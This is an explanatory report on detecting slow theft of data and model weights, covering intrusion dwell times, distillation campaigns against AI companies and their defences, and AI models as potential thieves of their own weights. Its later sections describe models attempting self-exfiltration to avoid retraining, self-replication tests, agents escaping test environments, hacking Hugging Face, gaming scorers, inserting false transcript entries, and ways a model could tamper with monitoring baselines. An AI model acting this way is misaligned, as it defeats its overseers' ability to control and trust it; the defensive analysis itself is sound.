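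Missing logs also make recorded dwell times less certain. If the oldest evidence is gone, investigators may be able to prove only that the intruder arrived by a certain date, and the true dwell time is then longer than the recorded one. Mandiant warns that skilled intruders also delete logs and alter file dates, so a company may be unable to work out what the intruders took and when. It recommends sending logs immediately to a central store that the intruder can't reach, and raising an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

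### Intrusions that nobody has found

Dwell times are known only for intrusions that somebody discovered, so they understate how long patient intruders stay, especially when a campaign is new. Suppose intruders enter 100 networks on the same day, and each has the same small chance of discovery every day, so that an intrusion lasts 1,000 days on average. After one year, defenders will have found about 31 of the intrusions, and the other 69 will still be going on. A report on the 31 would give an average dwell time of about 171 days.

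BRICKSTORM intrusions may also be undercounted, because statistics include only the intrusions that someone finds. The Stack reported that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that searched for the intruders to discover that they had been inside for some time. Companies could keep finding traces for at least two years after the warning, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

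The same gap makes it impossible to conclude that nobody has stolen a frontier model's weights. A buyer or government that secretly obtained them would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft or might not want to tell its customers and investors.

Published cases are also a poor measure of how often alarms work. Suppose 100 employees try to steal files, and rate-based alarms stop 90 of them on the first day. The companies dismiss these employees and publish nothing. Five of the other ten get caught a year later and appear in court, and nobody ever catches the last five. The public record would contain only the five thefts that the alarms missed and that later reached court, even though the alarms stopped 90% of the attempts.

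The number could just as well be one in ten, because companies rarely publish their detectors' failures. Yoder and colleagues removed details that could identify the victims, and did not describe which alarms each company had or how it had set them. Ding's case is unusual because a criminal trial made a company's monitoring partly public, but the court documents leave out the detector's threshold, how many alerts it produced, and whether anyone had reviewed and dismissed an earlier alert about him.

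### Small files and large ones

Most of the thieves in these cases wanted far less data than a thief of weights would. If each of Ding's 1,000 files was one megabyte, he took about a gigabyte over the whole year. At that pace, copying a 1-terabyte model would have taken him roughly 950 years.

A thief copying that model over 393 days, the average length of a BRICKSTORM intrusion, would have to move about 2.5 gigabytes a day. That is well above the 500 Mb a day that Marchetti and colleagues' ranking of suspicious machines reliably detected on an ordinary organisation's network. Long intrusions therefore don't imply that a company would fail to notice its weights leaving an internal machine, provided it measures that machine's traffic.

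The cases more closely match the theft of research documents, code and passwords, which can give a thief access to the weights. The BRICKSTORM intruders particularly targeted password stores. In one case, traces on a password server matched a tool that extracts and decrypts everything the server holds. Such a server could hold the key to an encrypted model backup, the only thing the thief in Rinberg and colleagues' example still needed.

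## What AI companies have seen in distillation campaigns

Model extraction leaves more evidence with the victim than most of these thefts do, because every question and answer passes through the company's servers. During 2026, several American AI companies published figures from their server records and accused competitors, most of them Chinese, of copying their models through networks of accounts. The figures give a first idea of how fast real campaigns run and what reveals them.

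### The February disclosures

Google found that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Khilar's simulated campaigns, at about 1,640 questions a week, would have taken more than a year to send that many. At about the same time, OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

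Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gave far more detail. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (a question and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account.

DeepSeek's alleged campaign was the smallest, at a little over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek was spreading the work across accounts to get more answers and avoid detection. This keeps the number of requests per account down, but here it also made the accounts resemble one another.

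Moonshot's campaign made over 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. The accounts were of several types and used different access routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges. Anthropic detected it while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Honest customers also hurry to try new models, so a switch like this is weak evidence against any one account, but stronger evidence against a large group that switches together.

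Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies largely based on request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also used infrastructure clues, and the campaign's timing matched the company's published product plans. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

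Anthropic used these clues to decide whom to blame, but they may not be what first caught its attention. It is less specific about what did, citing the volume, structure and focus of the prompts. Its example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A detector that judges accounts separately could easily miss this pattern, but a count of near-identical prompts across the whole service should show it.

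Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies allegedly bought it from proxy services, which resell access through their own accounts. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Because much of this traffic comes from ordinary users, the campaign gets closer to a perfect imitation of ordinary use, which no monitor could detect from the questions alone.

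### Two accusations against Alibaba

In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 28.8 million exchanges (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*). *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (The News International, 2026) reports that the campaign ran between April and June and that Anthropic called it the largest known attack on Claude. Each account averaged about 13 exchanges a day if the accounts were active from the start of April until the news came out, or about 27 if the campaign lasted half as long.

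Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then its figures for Alibaba were much larger. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 470 exchanges per account per day on average and about 860 on the busiest day.

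The periods overlap in May and June, so the two totals may include some of the same traffic. Even so, the accounts in the later disclosure were about 35 times as busy as those in the earlier one.

The September report accuses seven Chinese companies, and some of the methods it describes need no unusual queries. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists three: feeding Claude users' conversations with a company's own models, silently passing customers' requests on to Claude, and buying transcripts from resellers. In the second case, the questions come from real people who want answers. In the third, customers may have asked their questions long before anyone thought of training on the transcripts, so a query-rate alarm has nothing to detect.

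### The joint advisory

That same month, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

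The agencies describe campaigns that use several routes at once, including AI developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and resellers that automatically hide users' identities. Some companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The agencies advise AI companies to monitor how much accounts use relative to their subscriptions, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and accounts whose throughput resembles that of a large business.

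All three signals are rate-based, but they compare an account's usage with the plan it pays for or the kind of customer it claims to be. This avoids some of the weakness of a single threshold for all accounts. A personal subscription that sends as many requests as a software company is suspicious, even if that volume is normal for the company.

Parts of the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away. These slips don't disprove the main accusation, but they are reasons not to rely on the advisory for details.

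### Two prompts a day

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described the slowest campaign per account that any of the companies has reported. The operators tried to obtain protected reasoning, the working that a model writes for itself before it answers. Companies usually show customers only a summary of it. The operators got the model to repeat its hidden reasoning in a form they could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

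Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that low-level activity began on 1 July and gradually increased. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 4,000 users send 16,000 prompts that fitted the same extraction pattern, or about two per user per day. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

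| Campaign, as the company describes it | Exchanges or prompts | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Claude, April to June | 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 13 |
| Alibaba and Claude, May to July | 151 million | over 3,500 | about 470 |
| The same, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| OpenAI's July campaign, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

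No alarm on each account's total volume could catch an account that sends two prompts a day. An average of 13 a day is also ordinary for somebody who uses a chatbot at work, though a few accounts could have sent far more than the average. A rate of 470 a day would stand out on a personal subscription, but an alarm set for business customers would probably miss it, because a business whose software calls the model automatically may send thousands of requests a day.

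OpenAI could still see the July campaign because it counted the daily number of prompts, across all users, that asked a model to reproduce its protected reasoning in that particular way. Hardly any honest customer sends such prompts, so the count is normally close to zero, and even a few hundred are a large change, however many accounts they come from. This method only works once somebody has recognised the pattern.

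It isn't clear when OpenAI first noticed the campaign. Johnson writes that OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, which would mean it took four weeks to stop a campaign it knew about. But OpenAI's phrase is "earliest observed activity", which could also mean that it found the July activity in old logs after a later alarm. In that case, the gradual start went unnoticed until the campaign grew. OpenAI also fixed the flaw that made the method possible, and that protection doesn't depend on detecting attackers.

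### Bans and replacements

An operator with 20,000 accounts loses little when a company bans one. When Anthropic bans an account in one of these networks, a new one replaces it, according to the company's February post. Just Security says this takes a few hours. The American agencies describe software that automatically switches to another route when a company blocks the first.

Companies have therefore begun to ban whole networks of accounts together. OpenAI has been closing thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, and the number rose markedly in the summer, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese account of a report OpenAI published in November. Closing linked accounts at the same time gives the operator less chance to learn from the first bans and move the work to the remaining accounts. OpenAI says it wants distillers to get less data, more slowly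 and at a higher cost.

The number of bans is a poor measure of success. If operators open new accounts as quickly as the company closes old ones, tens of thousands of bans a week could mean that detection has improved, or just that new accounts are easy to get. The amount of useful data operators collect is a better measure, but it is much harder for a company to know.

### Linking accounts and checking identities

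To ban a network, the company first has to identify its accounts. The most useful clues in the disclosures are shared payment methods, related internet addresses, synchronised timing and request metadata, all of which are separate from the questions themselves. These clues don depend on how many questions an account asks, so working slowly doesn't remove them. They can also supply starting accounts for detectors that compare accounts' questions. Khilar's comparison could find nearly all of a campaign when it started from 30% of the accounts.

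Such clues are scarcer when requests come through a reseller that removes the customer's details. A campaign that spreads its requests across several AI companies and cloud providers also leaves each with only part of the evidence. The agencies therefore recommend that companies compare what they see. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI gave information about the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum.

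Linking accounts can also flag the wrong people. Colleagues at a university may share an internet address and a payment card. If a company closes every account connected to a suspicious one, a single mistaken link can cut off a whole department. Some people also use proxy networks only to get answers to their own questions, which may break the terms of service but isn't an attempt to copy the model.

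Identity checks make each new account harder to open. In February, Anthropic reported stricter checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters used most. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. These checks hinder attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, the tactic that rate-based alarms are worst at catching, and they work equally well against fast and slow campaigns.

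Identity checks are less effective against operators who use stolen payment cards or access keys stolen from customers, both of which ClawBeat mentions. A stolen key passes an identity check because it belongs to a real customer. However, it also has a history of normal use, which a new account lacks, so a CUSUM can compare the key's current traffic with a real baseline. The owner may also notice the bill.

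### Anthropic's October defences

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of model reasoning that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the reasoning tokens extracted are "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

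Anthropic concentrates on reasoning because it is the most useful material for training a copy. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained a student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 80.4% on a standard programming test. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. According to 新智元, OpenAI ran a similar comparison with two copies of the same base model, and the one trained on full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests.

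The first of the three layers of defence restricts who can read or alter Claude's reasoning. Distillers had been editing the record of Claude's earlier work in a conversation to get at protected reasoning, so developers who opened their accounts after 31 August 2026 can't edit that record on the newest models. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning.

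A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract a model's reasoning and blocks them. Anthropic says the classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1% and has stopped several new kinds of attack, including requests for the reasoning in another language.

The last layer penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after they began. At the average pace of the May-to-July campaign, an account would collect about 40 answers in two hours.

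The classifier judges what a request asks for, so it can block an attempt from an account that sends only two prompts a day. The tighter limits are rate-based, but they work quickly because they count extraction attempts, which are very rare among honest customers. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of an honest customer's requests and correctly flags half of a distiller's. Each of the distiller's requests then adds about 2.8 to the evidence on average. By the delay formula, a detector that raises one false alarm per million requests would need about five requests to identify the account. In practice it would do somewhat worse, because false flags cluster. A developer whose software happens to phrase requests like a distiller's will set off the classifier repeatedly.

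A false-positive rate of 0.1% is less of a problem here than for the imagined company whose security team received 1,000 false alarms a week, because nobody has to investigate a blocked request and the customer can usually try again. But on a service with a billion requests a day, that rate could still wrongly block up to a million requests daily, and customers now pay for blocked requests. Some developers also have to update their software to fit the new rules about reasoning.

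Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and given up "meaningful revenue". 许 relays its complaint that the industry's incentives discourage blocking distillers, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. If other developers do nothing, distillers can move to a less protected model.

The reduction of 90% to 99% covers only the reasoning that Anthropic recognises as stolen. It leaves out any stolen reasoning disguised in a way that neither the classifier nor the company's other methods detect. Some of the measures were also only a few weeks old in October, and the distillers had built their tools for the earlier rules, so the early results are weak evidence of what distillers will manage after months of adapting.

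Above all, the defences haven't been tested against a patient campaign that never asks for reasoning. Such a campaign could collect ordinary answers to ordinary questions, and neither the restrictions on reasoning nor the classifier that detects attempts to extract it would stop it. The copy would be worse, but the student model trained on summaries still scored 71.8%. The published comparison doesn't include that student's score before training, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of distillation a thief would lose without the reasoning.

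### Altering the answers

The American agencies also recommend subtly making the answers given to suspected distillers less useful for training. Anthropic was already working on such safeguards in February. Unlike a ban, this doesn't alert the operator immediately, so the operator may waste weeks collecting poor data.

The same agencies report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so altered answers may not fool them for long. Honest customers whom the company suspects by mistake could fare worse than under a ban, because they could appeal a ban but may never notice slightly worse answers. A low false-positive rate therefore matters more when altering answers than when blocking requests.

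### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. The ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. AI CERTs, a certification company, noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't respond publicly to the February accusations.

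The second half of the ministry's answer is true but doesn't address the complaint, which is about fake accounts and evaded restrictions. The first half is harder to dismiss, because very little of the evidence is public. OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July campaign. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this and declined to add any "for security reasons". OpenAI also acknowledged that it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

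Such secrecy is reasonable because publishing the clues would tell operators which traces to remove, but it means outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. Metadata that matches an employee's public profile is fairly strong evidence if Anthropic has described it correctly. Related internet addresses are weaker evidence because a proxy service has many customers, any of whom may have sent the questions.

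Critics also question the companies' motives. AI CERTs relays the suspicion that Anthropic, which faces lawsuits over its own training data, wants to gain political influence by drawing attention to foreign threats. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. In its November report, OpenAI also called on Congress to act. The companies' interest in the outcome is a reason to check their figures, especially the largest ones, but it doesn't make the figures false. Several companies and three government agencies have described similar methods, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' data.

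The word "theft" is also disputed. LawAI, a group of legal researchers, thinks distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to support a successful trade-secret claim under current American law. It also warns that the idea of theft has no limit if it covers every breach of a website's terms. It considers false identities and misrepresented credentials the more serious legal question. These deceptions are also among the features that best distinguish the alleged campaigns from an honest researcher who sends thousands of test questions from several accounts. From the questions alone, Khilar's best detector flagged the two about equally often.

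Even if every figure is right, the disclosures, like the reports of break-ins, cover only what somebody found, so they can't show what share of campaigns the companies miss. They do show that a low rate per account isn't enough to keep a campaign hidden when its accounts share a payment card or an unusual prompt. A company could estimate its misses by hiring a team to run a slow test campaign against its own service without warning the security staff. OpenAI has tested its defences with six AI models that act as attackers, but according to 新智元, the exercise measures whether a model can recognise an attempt to extract its reasoning. Such a test doesn't measure how long a slow network of ordinary-looking accounts would go undetected.

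## Evidence on AI models as patient adversaries

People carried out the distillation campaigns and the earlier break-ins and file thefts, but an AI model could also try to steal its own weights. Companies use their models for research and software work on their own servers, so a scheming model, one with hidden aims, could start with much closer access to the weights than any customer has.

### How a scheming model would differ from a human thief

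The model would have legitimate access. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), an internal research model might be able to run code on the company's servers and change its production systems, while an external chatbot can do neither. Unlike the BRICKSTORM intruders, who had to break in, a model would receive its access with its first task, so an alarm on unusual logins would have nothing to detect. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares such models with human insiders.

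A model might also know the company's systems well from reading their code or helping to write it. Many copies of it would work at once, and each could do too little to look unusual. But copies are easier to investigate than people. They share the same weights and much the same habits, so a company that catches one can search all the others' records for the same behaviour. It can also put the model in the same situation hundreds of times, and then shut down every copy.

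A human thief wants the model before it is out of date. A model whose only goal was to keep running might not have that deadline, but it could still lose its access when the company replaced it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, checking the server's answers stretches the theft of a 1-terabyte model to more than 200 days, which is longer than either gap between those releases. Companies may keep old models in use for a while, and a successor might continue the plan if it found out about it. Models often begin a task with no memory of earlier tasks, so a plan that lasts for months needs stored notes, which investigators can find.

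### What stays the same

An AI model exfiltrating model weights has to send as large a file as a human attacker would, and an egress limit applies to both. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that current models are so large that their covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that an internally used model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and may be harder.

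A stolen model also needs somewhere to run. Just loading a 1-terabyte file into memory would take 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Two such processors have recently rented for $5 to $8 an hour, so 14 would cost about $35 to $56 an hour. The model would have to get that money, find somebody willing to pay, or break into a computer with enough processors. Each of these can leave traces outside the company.

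A model could try to avoid moving its weights file by training a replacement on its own answers. Hintze tested this with a very small model (0.6 billion parameters). The replacement learned the instructions for making further copies almost exactly, but it learned only part of the original's knowledge, and the training took billions of tokens and days of processor time. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present.

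### Whether models try to copy themselves

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies in which models tried to copy what they took to be their own weights. No real weights left a server in either study. Meinke and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server when told that they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a control condition.

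A fair objection is that these settings were artificial, because the researchers supplied both a threat and an easy way to escape it, and the two rarely occur together in real work. The control condition supports this objection, since the model hardly ever tried to escape when it hadn't seen the alarming documents. But it also shows that the attempts weren't random, because they depended on what the model believed about its future.

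Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models control of a cluster of computers and put them under operational pressure, and over half of the models tried to replicate themselves. This is weaker evidence that the models were trying to survive, because starting extra copies is also an ordinary way to handle a heavy workload. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025.

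Later evidence from developers mostly concerns other kinds of misconduct. In 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models altered records, hid a code change or disobeyed a user to protect another model. It also reported substantial progress on its earlier tests, in which models had resorted to blackmail. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one case in which the model publicly posted confidential code against the user's intent and another in which it changed where a running program sent its data. Neither case involved model weights, but the second shows that a model with ordinary working tools can redirect outgoing data.

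### Whether they could

AI models' ability to replicate themselves has grown much faster than the evidence that they are inclined to. The UK institute's measure of self-replication skills rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, setting up the copy and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. But RepliBench scored each step separately, so a model could do well without completing the whole sequence.

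Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by telling an agent to break into a second computer through a flawed website, find login details there and install a working copy of a model. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered a question. The published success rates leave out attempts in which the agent refused the task, and including refusals lowers some rates by more than half.

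| Model | Refused | Succeeded when it didn't refuse | Succeeded in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. The largest copy was about 119 gigabytes, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In a separate run, after a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

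These tests were artificial too. The researchers told the agents to replicate and gave them the target's address. Each website had one easy flaw and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. The target also needed suitable processors, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such a machine would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

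They expect self-replication to produce visible signs, including large file transfers, unusual processor use and network scanning. But AI companies routinely move large models, and new copies could appear faster than staff can remove them. A patient thief poses the opposite problem by moving slowly. Under a cap of 1 terabyte a day, the 119 gigabytes would take nearly three hours to transfer even if the agent had the whole connection, and a transfer that size should stand out on any machine that doesn't normally send models out.

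### Agents that got out of their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

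OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated independently and reached a slightly different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the group.

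The agents worked fast. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a cheat for every task within four hours. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or about five a minute, according to The Decoder.

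OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. By OpenAI's timeline, this was about two weeks after the first message, although Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* describes the agents as communicating undetected for months. On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a machine tries many network entry points in turn. Staff traced it to the test and let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought down the software store, and investigators then found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July.

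The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July another OpenAI alarm went off over unusual requests to the system that manages identities and permissions, and the company made the connection the next day. The alarms had worked well enough because the agents were noisy, but the response was too weak. OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a serious alert from the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

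OpenAI is also adding detectors for unusual volumes on approved network connections. These would have had little to detect in this case, because the largest single file that OpenAI describes was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a 1-terabyte model, and the agents were bringing it in rather than sending it out.

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models were looking for a hidden piece of text that would complete the exercise. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. One model scanned about 9,000 targets. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour, before the package registry's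 own security system removed it. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs and found six, about 0.004%, that were involved in the incidents. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August while preparing records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A short break-in can therefore stay hidden as long as a patient one if nobody reads the right record.

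In a UK AI Security Institute study, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent faked identities to plant malware. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites press reports from September about OpenAI agents that used a German wiki as a message board and others that went rogue on government websites.

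### No known case of patience over weeks

None of these incidents shows a model deliberately working slowly over weeks to avoid detection. The OpenAI activity comes closest in length, at about ten weeks, from the first message on 12 May to the shutdown on 20 July. But it consisted of many separate runs, and the agents made no sustained effort to keep their traffic low. Their program on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds, whereas BRICKSTORM's operators installed a backdoor that stayed silent for months.

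The incident does show how a long campaign could continue through shared storage, even if no single model is patient. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents probably didn't intend this as a long-term plan, but a company that ends a suspicious run should still delete whatever the run left behind.

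### Using the company's computers without taking the weights

An AI model trying to get more computing power or work without supervision might have no reason to leave the company's network, which already has suitable processors, fast connections and a copy of the model's weights. Egress monitoring can't detect a model misusing the company's computers in this way, because no large transfer leaves the network.

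METR calls a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that these models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them robust against a serious effort to find and stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Some of the evidence came from a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how an evil Claude might start one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

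The assessment was voluntary, and companies could withdraw without public notice, so a company with worse results could have dropped out. Companies could also remove confidential details. METR states that it redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

A company could look for rogue deployments with a rate-based alarm on processor use, but research workloads vary widely, which would hide a small deployment. It can instead match every running job to a person who requested it. A job that nobody requested is suspicious however little processor time it uses. This check depends on an accurate list of approved jobs, which a model with administrator access might be able to edit.

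### A model that helps run the monitoring

Companies increasingly use models to sort alerts, write detection rules and maintain logs. An outsider can poison a baseline only through the traffic, but a model that helps run the detector might be able to change the baseline directly, for example by labeling suspicious weeks as normal. The detector would still count outgoing bytes correctly, but it would compare the count with the wrong baseline.

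No public case shows a model falsifying records to hide a theft. The nearest evidence comes from the Hugging Face incident, where METR found that agents had inserted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These entries were small tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different sets of runs.

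The defender can keep the original byte counts and a trusted early baseline where no model can change them, and have people approve any update. A fixed egress limit that the model can't change also helps, because it doesn't depend on a baseline.

### The case that present models lack long-term aims

Sceptics doubt that any present model would attempt a slow theft, because it would have to pursue the same goal for months. Air and colleagues, who worry about self-replication, concede that current systems may have no persistent motivation to replicate. In its three incidents, Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own", and none of the models tried to exfiltrate itself. OpenAI's agents went to great lengths, but their goal was a passing score. In the 2024 tests, attempts to escape depended on a particular threat.

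Irregular, the company that ran Anthropic's exercises, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the models mainly believed they were in simulations while they were acting on real systems. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is artificial can still do real damage when it is wrong. The incidents therefore also weaken the argument, often made by sceptics, that misbehaviour in artificial settings is weak evidence of what models will do in the real world.

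Training may also be making models more persistent. Air and colleagues argue that staying in operation and controlling more resources help a model complete a long task, so training on such tasks could encourage both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal use of a long-running model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, because some of those attempts had earned rewards. Even without a lasting wish to escape, a model with a month-long task and a reason to cheat might keep cheating for the whole month.

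The incidents so far fit the sceptics' reading better, because the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given, though by forbidden means. There is much less evidence on whether a model could hold a hidden aim for months. A scheming model would try to hide such an aim, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Most tests also end within hours or days, too soon to show what a model would still be pursuing after several weeks.
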